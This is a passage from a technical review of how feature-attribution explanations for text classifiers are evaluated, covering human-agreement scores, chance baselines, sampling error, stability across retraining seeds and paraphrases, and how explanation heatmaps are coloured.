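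Neither benchmark is therefore enough to determine whether LIME or input times gradient agrees better with people. The conflict most likely comes from a combination of aggregation and the strict formula. Anyone who has the attributions could test this with little work by rescoring the 2025 explanations with the norm and ordinary average precision.

### Reversals between models

The film-review scores from Mersha and colleagues show how much the ranking can change with the model, even when the texts, experts and formula stay the same. LRP falls from 0.64 on TinyBERT to 0.20 on DeBERTa, and from second place to fifth. Grad-CAM rises from 0.14 to 0.65, and from fifth place to third. Of the fifteen possible pairs of the six methods, five change order between the two models. A developer who chose LRP over Grad-CAM based on the TinyBERT results would have the lower-scoring method on any of the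 three largest models.

Mersha and colleagues attribute the trends to model complexity. They suggest LIME does well because it concentrates on the few words that matter in each text, while gradients become noisy in models with many weights. The scores do not fit this explanation well. Input times gradient and Grad-CAM are both gradient methods, and both match human judgement better on the larger models. LIME's score drops from 0.88 on TinyBERT to 0.70 on the much larger BERT-base before rising again. On tweets it drops from 0.76 to 0.47.

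The models also differ in more than size. XLM-R was trained on text in many languages and splits words differently from BERT, and DeBERTa uses a different kind of attention. LRP needs rules for passing relevance back through each type of layer, and a rule that works well for one model may work badly for another. LRP's score also falls across the three BERT models, which are the most similar, from 0.64 to 0.27 to 0.21, so the drop isn't due only to the change of model family. With only one model of each size, nobody can separate the effect of size from the effects of the other differences.

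The ranking of methods also changes within the older benchmark. Input times gradient with the norm comes first in five of the nine combinations that Atanasova and colleagues tested, but never on the CNN. For the CNN on film reviews, LIME came first with 0.125, and the mean version of input times gradient (0.121) beat the norm version (0.113). On tweets, the CNN's best method was saliency, with 0.816.

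More accurate classifiers do not always have explanations that agree better with people. On tweets, the CNN's score of 0.816 is higher than BERT's best score of 0.774, although BERT is more accurate there. This is an exception to Atanasova and colleagues' claim that explanations of the CNN and the LSTM always agree less with people than explanations of BERT. They take that pattern as a sign that better classifiers agree better with human reasoning. Their table supports the claim for sentence pairs and film reviews if one compares the best method for each classifier. They also note a similar exception on sentence pairs, where the LSTM is more accurate than the CNN but agrees less with people.

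Some of the agreement does not depend on training. On film reviews, saliency gets 0.108 when it explains a trained LSTM and 0.106 when it explains one with random weights, while a random order gets 0.079. On sentence pairs, the scores are 0.50 with training, 0.41 without it, and 0.30 for a random order. One possible explanation for the untrained scores is that the LSTM's structure gives larger gradients to words in certain positions, and people happen to mark more words there, as they do in the second sentence of e-SNLI's neutral pairs.

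It is therefore useful to compare explanations with those from an untrained copy of the classifier, as well as with a random order. For the LSTM on film reviews, this comparison shows that almost none of the agreement comes from what the network learned, which was very little (its F1 was 0.57).

### How high a score is by chance

Scores are also hard to compare between datasets, because the chance level rises with the share of words that people marked. This share is about 0.07 in the film reviews, 0.19 in the sentence pairs and 0.49 in the tweets. Input times gradient gets 0.774 on tweets and 0.193 on film reviews, but most of this difference comes from the chance level.

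Researchers often assume that a random order gets an average precision equal to this share. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that this is only an approximation and that the error is large for short lists. The reason is that each marked word counts towards the precision at its own rank, so a marked word at rank 1 gives a precision of 1 however few words people marked. The exact value for m marked words in a text of n words is

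chance = h + (1 − h) × (m − 1)/(n − 1), where h = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n

For the earlier example with two marked words out of seven, h is 0.37, so chance is 0.37 + 0.63 × 1/6 = 0.48. In a long text h is close to zero, and chance is close to the share of marked words.

The table compares the random score this formula gives for a text of average length with the random scores that Atanasova and colleagues measured. The last column rescales the score of input times gradient as (score − chance)/(1 − chance), so that the measured chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1.

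| Dataset | Share marked | Chance, calculated | Chance, measured | Input times gradient, norm | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.079 | 0.193 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.297 | 0.624 | 0.47 |
| Tweets | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.774 | 0.47 |

After rescaling, the method does equally well on sentence pairs and tweets, although the raw scores differ by 0.15. Guided backpropagation with the mean scores 0.589 on tweets, three times the best film-review score, but this is only 0.016 above chance. Rescaling removes only the part of the difference between datasets that a random order would produce. The datasets are still not fully comparable, because people may agree less about one kind of text than another, which limits how high any method can score.

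Chance levels also differ between studies that use the same texts. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) tests explanations on the same collection of film reviews as Atanasova and colleagues, but uses the more complete marks that DeYoung and colleagues collected for the test reviews. With these marks, a random order gets an AUPRC of 0.316, four times the 0.079 measured with the original marks. LIME's raw score is about three times as high as in the earlier study (0.379 compared with 0.127), but its rescaled scores are low in both (0.09 and 0.05).

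Another solution is to use a measure whose chance level is the same for every text, such as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a random order gets 0.5 however many words people marked. *LIME-LLM* uses this measure to compare LIME with a new version that has a language model rewrite the text instead of deleting words. It reports that the new version beats LIME by 34% on film-review sentences, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on sentences from a dataset about grammar.

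Percentages like these need to be read alongside the chance level. No score can exceed 1, so if the new version beats LIME by 135% on the grammar data, LIME scored at most 1/2.35, or 0.43, which is worse than a random order. On HateXplain, LIME scored at most 0.53. The large percentages are partly a result of comparing the new method with one that did no better than guessing, and they are weak evidence of how well the new method itself agrees with people.

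Even an overall score that combines several measures needs a random baseline. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The measures included human agreement, faithfulness and how well explanations reveal the classifier's confidence. For BERT on film reviews, a random order scored 0.517, higher than four of the nine versions they tested: Shapley values (0.481), input times gradient with the mean (0.432), occlusion (0.323) and guided backpropagation with the mean (0.236).

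Shapley values agreed with people more than twice as much as the random order did on these reviews, so their low average must come from the other measures. On the faithfulness test, for example, the random order did about as well as the best method and much better than Shapley values. A ranking that left out the random order would not show that some of the averages were worse than random.

The combined scores reported by Mersha and colleagues contain errors. Each should be a plain average of four measures, but for Grad-CAM on film reviews with BERT-large, the four published values average 0.24 and the paper gives a combined score of 0.69. SHAP also has the same combined score on both datasets for four of the five models, although its separate scores differ. These errors do not affect the separate scores for human agreement, but they make the combined table an unreliable basis for choosing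 a method.

### How much the choice of texts matters

A study with 100 texts would have got slightly different scores with another 100 from the same source. This sampling error depends on how much a method's score varies from text to text. Mersha and colleagues do not report this variation, so estimating the error requires an assumption. Suppose the scores for single texts have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

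The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is 0.025 for 100 texts and 0.035 for 50. About 95% of samples give an average within two standard errors of the true value. The table shows this range for one method's average and for the difference between two methods.

| Quantity | 50 texts | 100 texts |
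|---|---|---|
| One method's average | ±0.07 | ±0.05 |
| Difference, each method on its own texts | ±0.10 | ±0.07 |
| Difference, both methods on the same texts | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

The last row is for a paired comparison, in which a researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's on each text and then calculates the standard error of the differences. This removes the variation that the methods share. Some texts, such as a short review with one obvious insult, are easy for every method, and others are hard for all of them. If one method scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three texts and another scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, both vary widely, but the first is ahead by 0.1 every time. The row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two methods' scores. If the correlation were 0.5, the ranges would be ±0.07 and ±0.05.

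These ranges help show which results in the 2025 table are firm. LRP's fall of 0.44 between TinyBERT and DeBERTa is far too large to be due to the choice of texts. On tweets with BERT-base, LIME scores 0.10 below SHAP. That gap is also outside every range for 100 texts, so LIME's one defeat is probably real for that setup. LRP leads SHAP by only 0.03 in the same column, so it is unclear which of them came first. On film reviews, SHAP and Grad-CAM swap places twice as the models get larger, but two of the gaps involved are 0.02 and 0.01, which could easily be noise.

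When many comparisons are made, a few differences will look real by chance. The 2025 table has fifteen pairs of methods in each of ten combinations, or 150 comparisons. Even if no method were better than another, about seven of these differences would fall outside the 95% range. The changes in rank between tasks under the Interpretation Quality Score also need caution, because they came from only 50 texts per task.

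Larger test sets make smaller differences meaningful. Atanasova and colleagues used 2,748 tweets, so a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a range of only ±0.01 for one method's average. On those tweets, input times gradient scores 0.03 higher than LIME. For their 199 film reviews the range is ±0.035, though this is probably too wide because the scores on film reviews are all low. The "±" figures printed beside their scores measure the variation between five training runs of the same classifier, so a score marked "±0.005" can still change by much more than that with a different set of test reviews.

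A researcher may also want to know whether a low score is better than chance. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives formulas for the mean and variance of a random order's score when only the top k items count. A researcher can use these to work out how often a random order would do as well as the method, without simulating thousands of random orders.

These calculations don't account for the choice of annotators. If the same three experts mark 1,000 texts instead of 100, the ranges in the table shrink by two-thirds, but the scores still reflect those three people's opinions.

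### Other tasks

The ranking of methods also reverses on other tasks. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, trained BERT-base to recognise short statements that contain gender stereotypes. Crowd workers marked the words that made each statement a stereotype, and 1,371 correctly classified statements had usable marks from three people. Jeyaraj and Delany built two references, one from words marked by at least two workers and one from words marked by all three. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between each reference and each method's top words.

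| Method | Marked by at least two | Marked by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |

LIME ranks last against the broader reference but second against the narrower one, which contains only words that all three workers marked. SHAP drops from second to last. The words "woman", "men", "man" and "male" make up 84% of the narrower reference. LIME chose more openly gendered words than the other methods and fewer words per text, so it suits this reference better. A person looking for subtle stereotypes, such as descriptions of women as caring, would learn more from the broader reference, where LIME ranks last.

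The thresholds may account for part of these differences. Jeyaraj and Delany tuned a separate threshold for each method to give the best overlap with the human marks. SHAP, attention and integrated gradients then shared 93–96% of the words they selected, far more than these methods usually share. That could happen if the thresholds were so low that each method selected nearly every word in a short statement, apart from the stop words the study had excluded. The overlap scores would then be weak evidence of how the three methods rank words.

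Jeyaraj and Delany repeated the test on hate speech and on IMDB film reviews, and LIME came last on both. On hate speech its overlap was 0.44, compared with 0.65 for SHAP. On the reviews no method exceeded 0.12, and LIME got 0.05 on positive reviews and 0.04 on negative ones, about half of what attention got. Mersha and colleagues also explained BERT-base on IMDB reviews, but in their study LIME scored 0.70 and attention 0.15. The two methods therefore rank in the opposite order, even though the model and the source of the reviews are the same. The studies again differ in the reference, the formula and the cut-off. Jeyaraj and Delany's reference is particularly weak for the positive reviews, because at least two workers marked the same word in only 92 of 850 reviews.

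*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* reports that attention and LIME switched order between two datasets of abusive posts. On the English posts of HateXplain, when only the top words counted, attention overlapped most with human marks (IoU 0.33) and LIME overlapped least (0.09). On BullySent, a set of about 6,500 posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME overlapped most (0.27) and attention scored 0.11. The paper suggests that LIME is better at capturing cues in mixed-language posts.

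Other explanations are just as plausible. The paper used RoBERTa for the English posts and XLM-R for the mixed-language posts. Each method also explained its own classifier, which was trained to make that method's explanations match human marks, so the scores compare different models as well as different methods. LIME's lead on BullySent also depends on the cut-off. When the paper keeps all words above a threshold instead of a fixed number of top words, LIME's IoU falls to 0.11, just below the 0.12 of attention and integrated gradients.

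The ranking changes again on a specialist task. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* tests methods on film reviews and on invasion biology abstracts, which are labelled by the hypothesis each study addresses. Shapley values score higher than integrated gradients on the film reviews (0.442 against 0.376) and slightly lower on the abstracts (0.309 against 0.315). The gap on the abstracts is too small to show that integrated gradients are better for scientific text, but the clear advantage of Shapley values on film reviews does not carry over.

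The ranking of SHAP above attention is more stable. SHAP agrees better with people than attention does in all ten combinations that Mersha and colleagues tested. Firmawan and Darnoto found the same order on four models and two datasets with a faithfulness test, which removes each method's top words and measures the effect on the prediction. But the order doesn't hold on the gender stereotypes, where attention was level with SHAP against the broader reference and ahead of it against the narrower one.

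## Do explanations survive retraining the model or rewording the text?

The models in these comparisons differed in size, design or purpose, so some difference between their explanations is to be expected. A stricter test retrains the same model and changes only the random seed, a number the team picks arbitrarily. When a team adapts BERT to a task, the seed determines the starting weights of the layer that outputs the labels, the order of the training texts, and which neurons the software switches off at each step. If a new seed leaves the accuracy the same but moves the highlights to other words, a human agreement score for one trained model depends partly on the choice of seed.

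Another test keeps the same model and changes the text slightly, for example by replacing a few words with synonyms. If the prediction stays the same, a user would expect much the same explanation.

### Models that differ only by chance

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, set two conditions for a fair comparison. The models must be equivalent, meaning that their training differed only in its random choices and their accuracies do not differ significantly. They must also all give the same label to each text compared. There is then no reason to prefer one model to another, so if the explanations varied with no pattern, choosing which one to show a user would be arbitrary.

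Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, give a test for equivalence. Let a and b be the best and worst accuracies in a group of models, p the average of the two, and t the number of test texts:

z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/t)

The models count as equivalent if z is no higher than 1.96. With 1,000 test texts and accuracies around 96%, this allows the best and worst models to differ by up to about 1.2 percentage points. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 models and kept the 100 most accurate, which met this criterion.

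Explanations vary more when more of the network is retrained. The same paper trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, in two ways, updating either every weight or only the final classification layers. It then took the seven top words from each model's explanation of a 51-word text. Across 100 seeds, the partly trained models' explanations drew on only ten different words, while those of the fully trained models drew on most of the words in the text.

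The source of the randomness may matter too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing the data order or which neurons were switched off generally left explanations fairly consistent, though some models with nearly identical performance relied on different parts of the input. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that perform equally well.)

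### One hundred models and 42 readers

Variation between models is easier to judge when compared with variation between people. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, measured both on the same texts. The task was to classify excerpts from French-language newspapers and news sites as news or opinion. They trained CamemBERT 100 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the seed, and explained its predictions for ten excerpts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They chose LRP because it always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so random sampling in the method cannot cause any differences.

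The readers were 26 journalism students and 16 other native French speakers. They chose a label and then highlighted the words behind their choice as slightly important, important or very important, which Bogaert and colleagues coded as 0.33, 0.66 and 1. The ten excerpts came from the only 16, in a set of 60, that every student had labelled the same way. These were clear cases, so readers may agree less about ordinary articles.

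For eight of the ten excerpts, all 100 models gave the same label. One of the other two was an opinion piece that 43 models labelled opinion and 57 labelled news, although every reader called it opinion. Bogaert and colleagues used only explanations from models that gave the correct label in their measurements.

Their similarity measure treats an explanation as a list of numbers, one per word. They calculate the Pearson correlation between each model's list and the average of all the other models' lists, then average these correlations. The result is 1 if all the explanations have the same pattern and about 0 if they are random.

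The measure also works for shorter explanations, in which only the top k words keep their scores and the rest get zero. With k = 1, it measures agreement on the single most important word. Readers often marked several words as very important, so Bogaert and colleagues made one version of the explanation for each of these words and averaged the results. With 100 models and a text of 100 words, the score would be about 0.70 if the models divided evenly between two top words and about 0.27 if they divided evenly among ten.

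Readers agreed on the top word more than models did. Both groups agreed less on the top word than on all words, but the drop was much larger for models. When all words counted, the models' agreement scores levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 on news and 0.4 to 0.5 on opinion, and the readers' advantage shrank or reversed. Readers were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces, perhaps because these contain obvious signs of the writer's attitude, while models were more consistent on news.

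Agreement scores computed over all words make the models look more consistent than a user would find them. On news excerpts, which were 69 to 129 tokens long, the score kept rising until the explanation included about 60 words, so much of the agreement comes from words far down the ranking. Someone who looks at a heatmap will notice the few darkest words, on which the models agree least.

Even a correlation of 0.7 doesn't show that models rely on the same evidence. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested the measure on ten-word sentences with planted evidence, the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They trained RoBERTa models with different seeds and kept 100 equivalent ones, all with perfect accuracy. LRP gave a high score only to the name, and the models' explanations were almost perfectly similar.

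They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. LRP can score only words that are present, and no word in these sentences identified the class. The similarity was still about 0.7. The explanations shared a slight emphasis on the beginning and end of the sentence and on the words around the replacement, which was enough to produce a high correlation. The newspaper excerpts are much longer, so this may not explain the scores on news. But Bogaert and colleagues also saw extra weight on the first and last tokens of sentences, which readers did not highlight.

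The readers' highlights and the models' explanations also emphasised different kinds of words. In one news excerpt, readers mostly highlighted sources, dates and figures, while LRP gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "commente" ("comments"). In an opinion piece, readers highlighted loaded verbs such as "gausser" ("mock"), while LRP highlighted connectives such as "toutefois" ("however"). Quotation marks and reporting verbs are recognised signs of news writing, so the models' explanations may be reasonable even where they differ from the readers' highlights.

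### Sorting scores into colours

Readers highlighted words in three colours, but LRP produces continuous scores. To make the two comparable, Bogaert and colleagues sorted the LRP scores into four categories, from unmarked to very important. One version used equal ranges, so any score above 0.75 counted as very important. The other set the limits separately for each text, so that each colour covered as many words as it did in the readers' highlights.

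Sorting raised the models' similarity on the top word and lowered it on all words, bringing both figures closer to the readers'. Sorting based on the readers' highlights had the larger effect. Bogaert and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may be artificial, because sorting creates ties, which can inflate a correlation even when agreement hasn't changed.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose two models score the four words of a text as follows.

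| Word | Model A | Model B | Category for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.76 | Very important |
| Second | 0.78 | 0.78 | Very important |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.80 | Very important |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.10 | Unmarked |

Before sorting, the models have different top words, and their similarity at k = 1 is −0.33. After sorting, three words tie for first place in both explanations. The procedure makes a version for each tied word, and the similarity rises to +0.33. Only the way of recording the scores has changed, not the models or their explanations.

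The similarity scores also compare models with other models and readers with other readers. When the two scores move closer together, models and readers have become about equally consistent within their own groups, but the models may still highlight different words from the readers. Matching the number of words in each colour makes the heatmaps look more alike by design.

### Randomisation tests

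In an earlier study, *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets. They trained each model with two seeds instead of 100, which gave different starting weights to the layers above the encoder (the part of the network already trained on large amounts of text). For comparison, they made a third model by replacing the weights of those upper layers in the first model with random ones.

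For each pair of models, the Jaccard overlap compares the top 25% of tokens according to each explanation. The table gives the averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothGrad averages saliency over several copies of the input with added noise.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and partly random model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
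| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14%. The trained models' explanations are therefore far more alike than expected by chance, but a sizeable part of the highlighting changes with the seed. With saliency, a trained model's explanations are as similar to those of a model with random upper layers as to those of the same model retrained with another seed. Only Kernel SHAP clearly separates the two cases.

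Zafar and colleagues count both results as failures of the methods. They base the first judgement on implementation invariance, the principle that two models must have identical explanations if they give identical outputs for every possible input. Their trained models do not meet that condition. The models agreed on most test texts but could still have given different outputs when words were removed from those texts, and Kernel SHAP computes its scores from such outputs. If the outputs did differ, Kernel SHAP would be wrong to give both models the same scores.

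The comparison with the random model is also weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. Zafar and colleagues call this model "untrained", but it kept the first model's encoder, and only its upper layers were random. The two models therefore shared most of their computation, and gradients that pass back through the same encoder may well pick out similar tokens. Still, even when a saliency heatmap looks sensible, readers can't assume that the highlighted words reflect what the classifier learned about the labels.

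They also found that removing the top-ranked words changed even the random model's predictions faster than removing random words did. They treat this as another warning sign, but a faithful method should find such words, because a classifier with random upper layers still responds to some words more than others.

### Rewording the text

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoder models, which generate text and can classify by answering a prompt. The decoders were versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers altered film reviews and news items in several ways and explained each version with occlusion. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changed, and the top-5 overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the five highest-scoring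 words before and after the text was altered.

| Model | Flip rate | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.894 |

The decoders look far more stable than the encoders, but most of the gap comes from deleting and shuffling words rather than from rewording. Deleting words gave a flip rate of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling nearby words gave 0.692 and 0.221. Replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, rarely changed the top word in either group, with flip rates of about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders. These last figures are the relevant ones for judging whether an explanation survives a paraphrase, and they differ little between the two groups.

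Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of model type from the effect of size, since the decoders have at least 50 times as many parameters as the encoders. Three details of the method could also have widened the gap.

The first is the rule for ties, which makes the leftmost word the top word when several have the same score. A large model may be so confident that removing any one word leaves its probability at 1. Every word then scores zero, and the first word is the top word both before and after the change. The explanation would be perfectly stable but contain no information. Counting the ties would show how often this happened.

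The printed formula for the flip rate also identifies the top word by its position in the text. If the software follows the formula, deleting the second word of a review moves a top word from tenth place to ninth and counts as a flip, even though the word is the same. This would raise the flip rate for deletion and shuffling but not for synonym replacement. It also wouldn't raise the rate for a model whose tied scores always make the first word the top word.

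The encoders' predictions are suspiciously stable as well. The proportion of cases in which RoBERTa's label stayed the same was 1.000 on all three datasets, even though some versions had lost a fifth of their words. A working sentiment classifier should sometimes change its answer when such a deletion removes "not" or "atrocious". A classifier that gave every text the same label would produce this result, and its word scores would be mostly noise. The encoders' accuracy on the original texts would show whether this is what happened.

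Zhang and colleagues usefully recalculated the flip rates using only cases in which the label stayed the same, and the gap between encoders and decoders remained. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), a study of image classifiers, explains why this check is necessary. If the prediction changes, the explanation should usually change too, so a measure that includes these cases conflates a sensitive model with a fragile explanation.

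Another study appears to contradict the low flip rates for synonyms. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced about 20% of words with synonyms and reported in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* that the stability of SHAP explanations for BERT fell by 11–14%. On test sentences from film reviews, for example, the stability score dropped from 0.110 to 0.095.

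Their score, however, is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of different texts with the same label, not between those of a text and its paraphrase. Two positive reviews may praise a film in different words and in different places, so even a perfect explanation method would score low. The drop means that explanations of different reviews became slightly less alike after the replacement. To test whether the explanation of any one review changed, Sakib and colleagues could instead pair each review with its paraphrase.

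### A consistency score that favours attention

Mersha and colleagues' benchmark tests the effect of retraining with a measure they call consistency. They train two models of the same type with different seeds. For each text, they calculate the distance between the two models' attention weights, averaged over all layers, and the distance between the two explanations. The consistency score is the Spearman correlation between these distances across the texts. A high score means that explanations tend to differ more on texts where attention differs more.

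Attention maps score 0.9999 on all five models and both datasets. This is almost inevitable because the explanations are themselves attention weights, so the score correlates two nearly identical measures of the distance between sets of attention weights. It doesn't measure whether attention maps are good explanations, or even whether they stay the same after retraining.

The other methods' scores are also hard to interpret as stability. Suppose the attention distances for three texts are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the explanation distances are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The explanations change a lot with the seed, but the consistency score is a perfect 1 because both sets of distances are in the same order. A method whose explanations barely changed could score much lower if its explanation distances were in a different order from the attention distances.

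Grad-CAM's scores are between −0.83 and −0.97, which would mean that its explanations are most alike where attention differs most. It is more likely that one side of the correlation used a similarity and the other a distance, which would reverse the sign. Mersha and colleagues list cosine similarity among the possible distance measures, but it is high when two lists are alike, while a distance is low.

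The score also assumes that attention shows how a model reasons, but researchers disagree about whether it does. A method that accurately reported a difference between two models would score lower if the difference lay outside the attention weights.

### Four causes of instability

An explanation or its score may change because of the models, the explanation method, the metric or the people who supplied the reference. Each cause needs its own test, with everything else held fixed.

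| Possible cause | Keep the same | Change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models use different evidence | Text and explanation method | The model, then the words in the text | Deleting a word affects mainly the model whose explanation highlighted it |
| The method is noisy | Text and model | The method's random seed | The explanation changes between runs |
| The metric is fragile | The explanations | The formula, cut-off or scale | The verdict on stability changes |
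| The human reference is noisy | Explanation and metric | The people who mark the text | The human agreement score changes |

Two equivalent models may have different explanations for the same text because they use different evidence, and deleting words can test this. Suppose a review calls a film both "atrocious" and "dreadful", and each model gives it a 95% probability of being negative. The explanation of model A highlights "atrocious", and that of model B highlights "dreadful". If deleting "atrocious" lowers A's probability to 60% and B's only to 94%, and deleting "dreadful" does the reverse, the models use different evidence and both explanations are right. If every deletion affects both models equally, the explanations should not differ, and the explanation method is at fault. The researcher should also delete both words together, because the probability from a model that can rely on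 either word may not change until both are gone.

Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as a reason for their results. It could also explain the variation among the 100 CamemBERT models, since a newspaper excerpt contains many signs of its genre. But using LRP doesn't prove this, because a deterministic method can still be inaccurate, and it may produce different heatmaps for models whose small internal differences don't affect the prediction. The sentences with "John" and "James" are somewhat reassuring, because LRP found the right word in nearly every model, but a single decisive name is much easier to find than the style of an article.

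Explaining the same prediction several times shows whether the explanation method is noisy. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, says only methods with a random element need this test. LIME is one of them, because it makes altered copies of the text by deleting words at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes running LIME repeatedly and counting how many features each pair of runs has in common. If the overlap rises when LIME uses more altered copies, random sampling caused some of the differences between runs.

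Rerunning an explanation method can also rule out sampling as the cause of differences between explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), which used mostly tables of data, ran an exact version of SHAP ten times on the same model and input and got identical scores, so the differences it found between models could not come from sampling. It also compared pairs of neural networks that made the same predictions. In 34% of comparisons, the rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5.

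Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tested whether unstable explanations come from the model or from the explanation method. They added noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the model, or directly to the output probabilities, which bypasses it. Only the noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings produced by LIME and two Shapley methods. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of the instability.

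But the second result may follow from the arithmetic alone. Their formula has one noise value per label, not one for each altered copy of the text. If every copy gets the same noise, all of LIME's weights are multiplied by the same number, which doesn't change their order if the number is positive. If every copy got its own noise, the ranking should have changed a lot, because the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1 and probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that the methods are reliable, and rerunning the methods is a more direct test.

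A researcher can check whether a stability result depends on the metric by saving the explanations and scoring them in several ways. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that explanations can look stable by measures based on the size of the scores even when their top-ranked features differ substantially. Correlation can also miss differences. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* points out that adding a constant to every word's score in one explanation leaves its correlation with the others unchanged, though the heatmap would be darker all over. The signal-to-noise ratio detects that change but can miss cases in which two models rank the words differently.

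Differences in scale can also look like differences in stability. Mersha and colleagues measure robustness as the average change in a word's score after a small change to the text. On film reviews with BERT-base, this is 0.0023 for attention maps and 0.54 for LRP. Attention weights add up to 1 over the whole text, so in a review of 231 tokens, the average length in that dataset, the average weight is only 0.0043. Unless Mersha and colleagues rescaled the weights, a change of 0.0023 is about half the average weight, even though the raw scores make attention look over 200 times as robust as LRP. Dividing each method's change by its average score would make the comparison fairer.

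**A noisy human reference.** Noise in people's marks affects only scores that compare explanations with those marks, so it played no part in the correlations between CamemBERT models, for example. To test for it, a researcher can divide the annotators into two random groups and score the same explanation against each group's marks. With 42 readers, each group would still have 21, but most datasets have only about three annotators per text. The random error in an average of three people's marks is about 3.7 times as large as in an average of 42. A change in a human agreement score after retraining means little if swapping the annotators changes the score just as much.

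### Stable but uninformative explanations

An explanation can pass every test of stability and still give the user no information about the classifier. For example, an explanation that always highlights the first word of a text would be the same for all 100 models, every rerun and almost any paraphrase, and the correlation between models would be exactly 1.

In the results of Mersha and colleagues, attention maps have the best scores for consistency and robustness but the lowest for contrastivity, which measures how far explanations for different labels differ. Their contrastivity is between 0.04 and 0.18, and no other method scores below 0.33. This is expected, because a model's attention weights for a text are the same whichever label one asks about. Attention maps are therefore stable but give little help to a user who wants to know why a review was labelled negative and not positive.

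An explanation should sometimes change when a model is retrained. The 43 models that labelled the disputed excerpt as opinion and the 57 that labelled it as news had almost no top words in common. For the first group, LRP most consistently highlighted "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right to", which readers also considered the most important word. For the second, it most consistently highlighted a verb inside a quotation. The two tokens prominent in both groups were just the first two in the text. A method that gave all 100 models the same explanation would have hidden the reason they disagreed.

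A simpler classifier can make explanations stable while keeping them informative. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* also tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text. Its training always reached the same solution, so its explanations were identical every time, but it was slightly less accurate than CamemBERT. Because this stability came from the model, changing the explanation method could not make CamemBERT's explanations equally stable without hiding real differences between its trained versions.

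## What can be learned by looking at heatmaps?

Researchers often present an explanation method without scoring it. They print a few short texts with the words coloured, point out, for example, that "atrocious" is dark in a negative review, and call the highlights sensible. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) found that 32 of 50 papers had either no standardised evaluation or only an informal one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which isn't limited to text, found that 33% of papers relied on examples alone, and that this share was falling.

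Tests with people are much rarer. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI report one. The estimate counts only papers found by a keyword search, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

### How the picture is made

Attribution methods produce numbers, and software libraries differ in how they turn those numbers into colours. In the text plot of SHAP, a library for Shapley values, red words raise the model's output and blue words lower it. In Captum, another library of explanation methods, green words raise the output and red words lower it. If "atrocious" is red, it is therefore evidence for the label in SHAP but against it in Captum.

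Captum's code also clips every score to the range −1 to 1, so scores of 1.5 and 4 get the same shade of green unless the user rescales them first.

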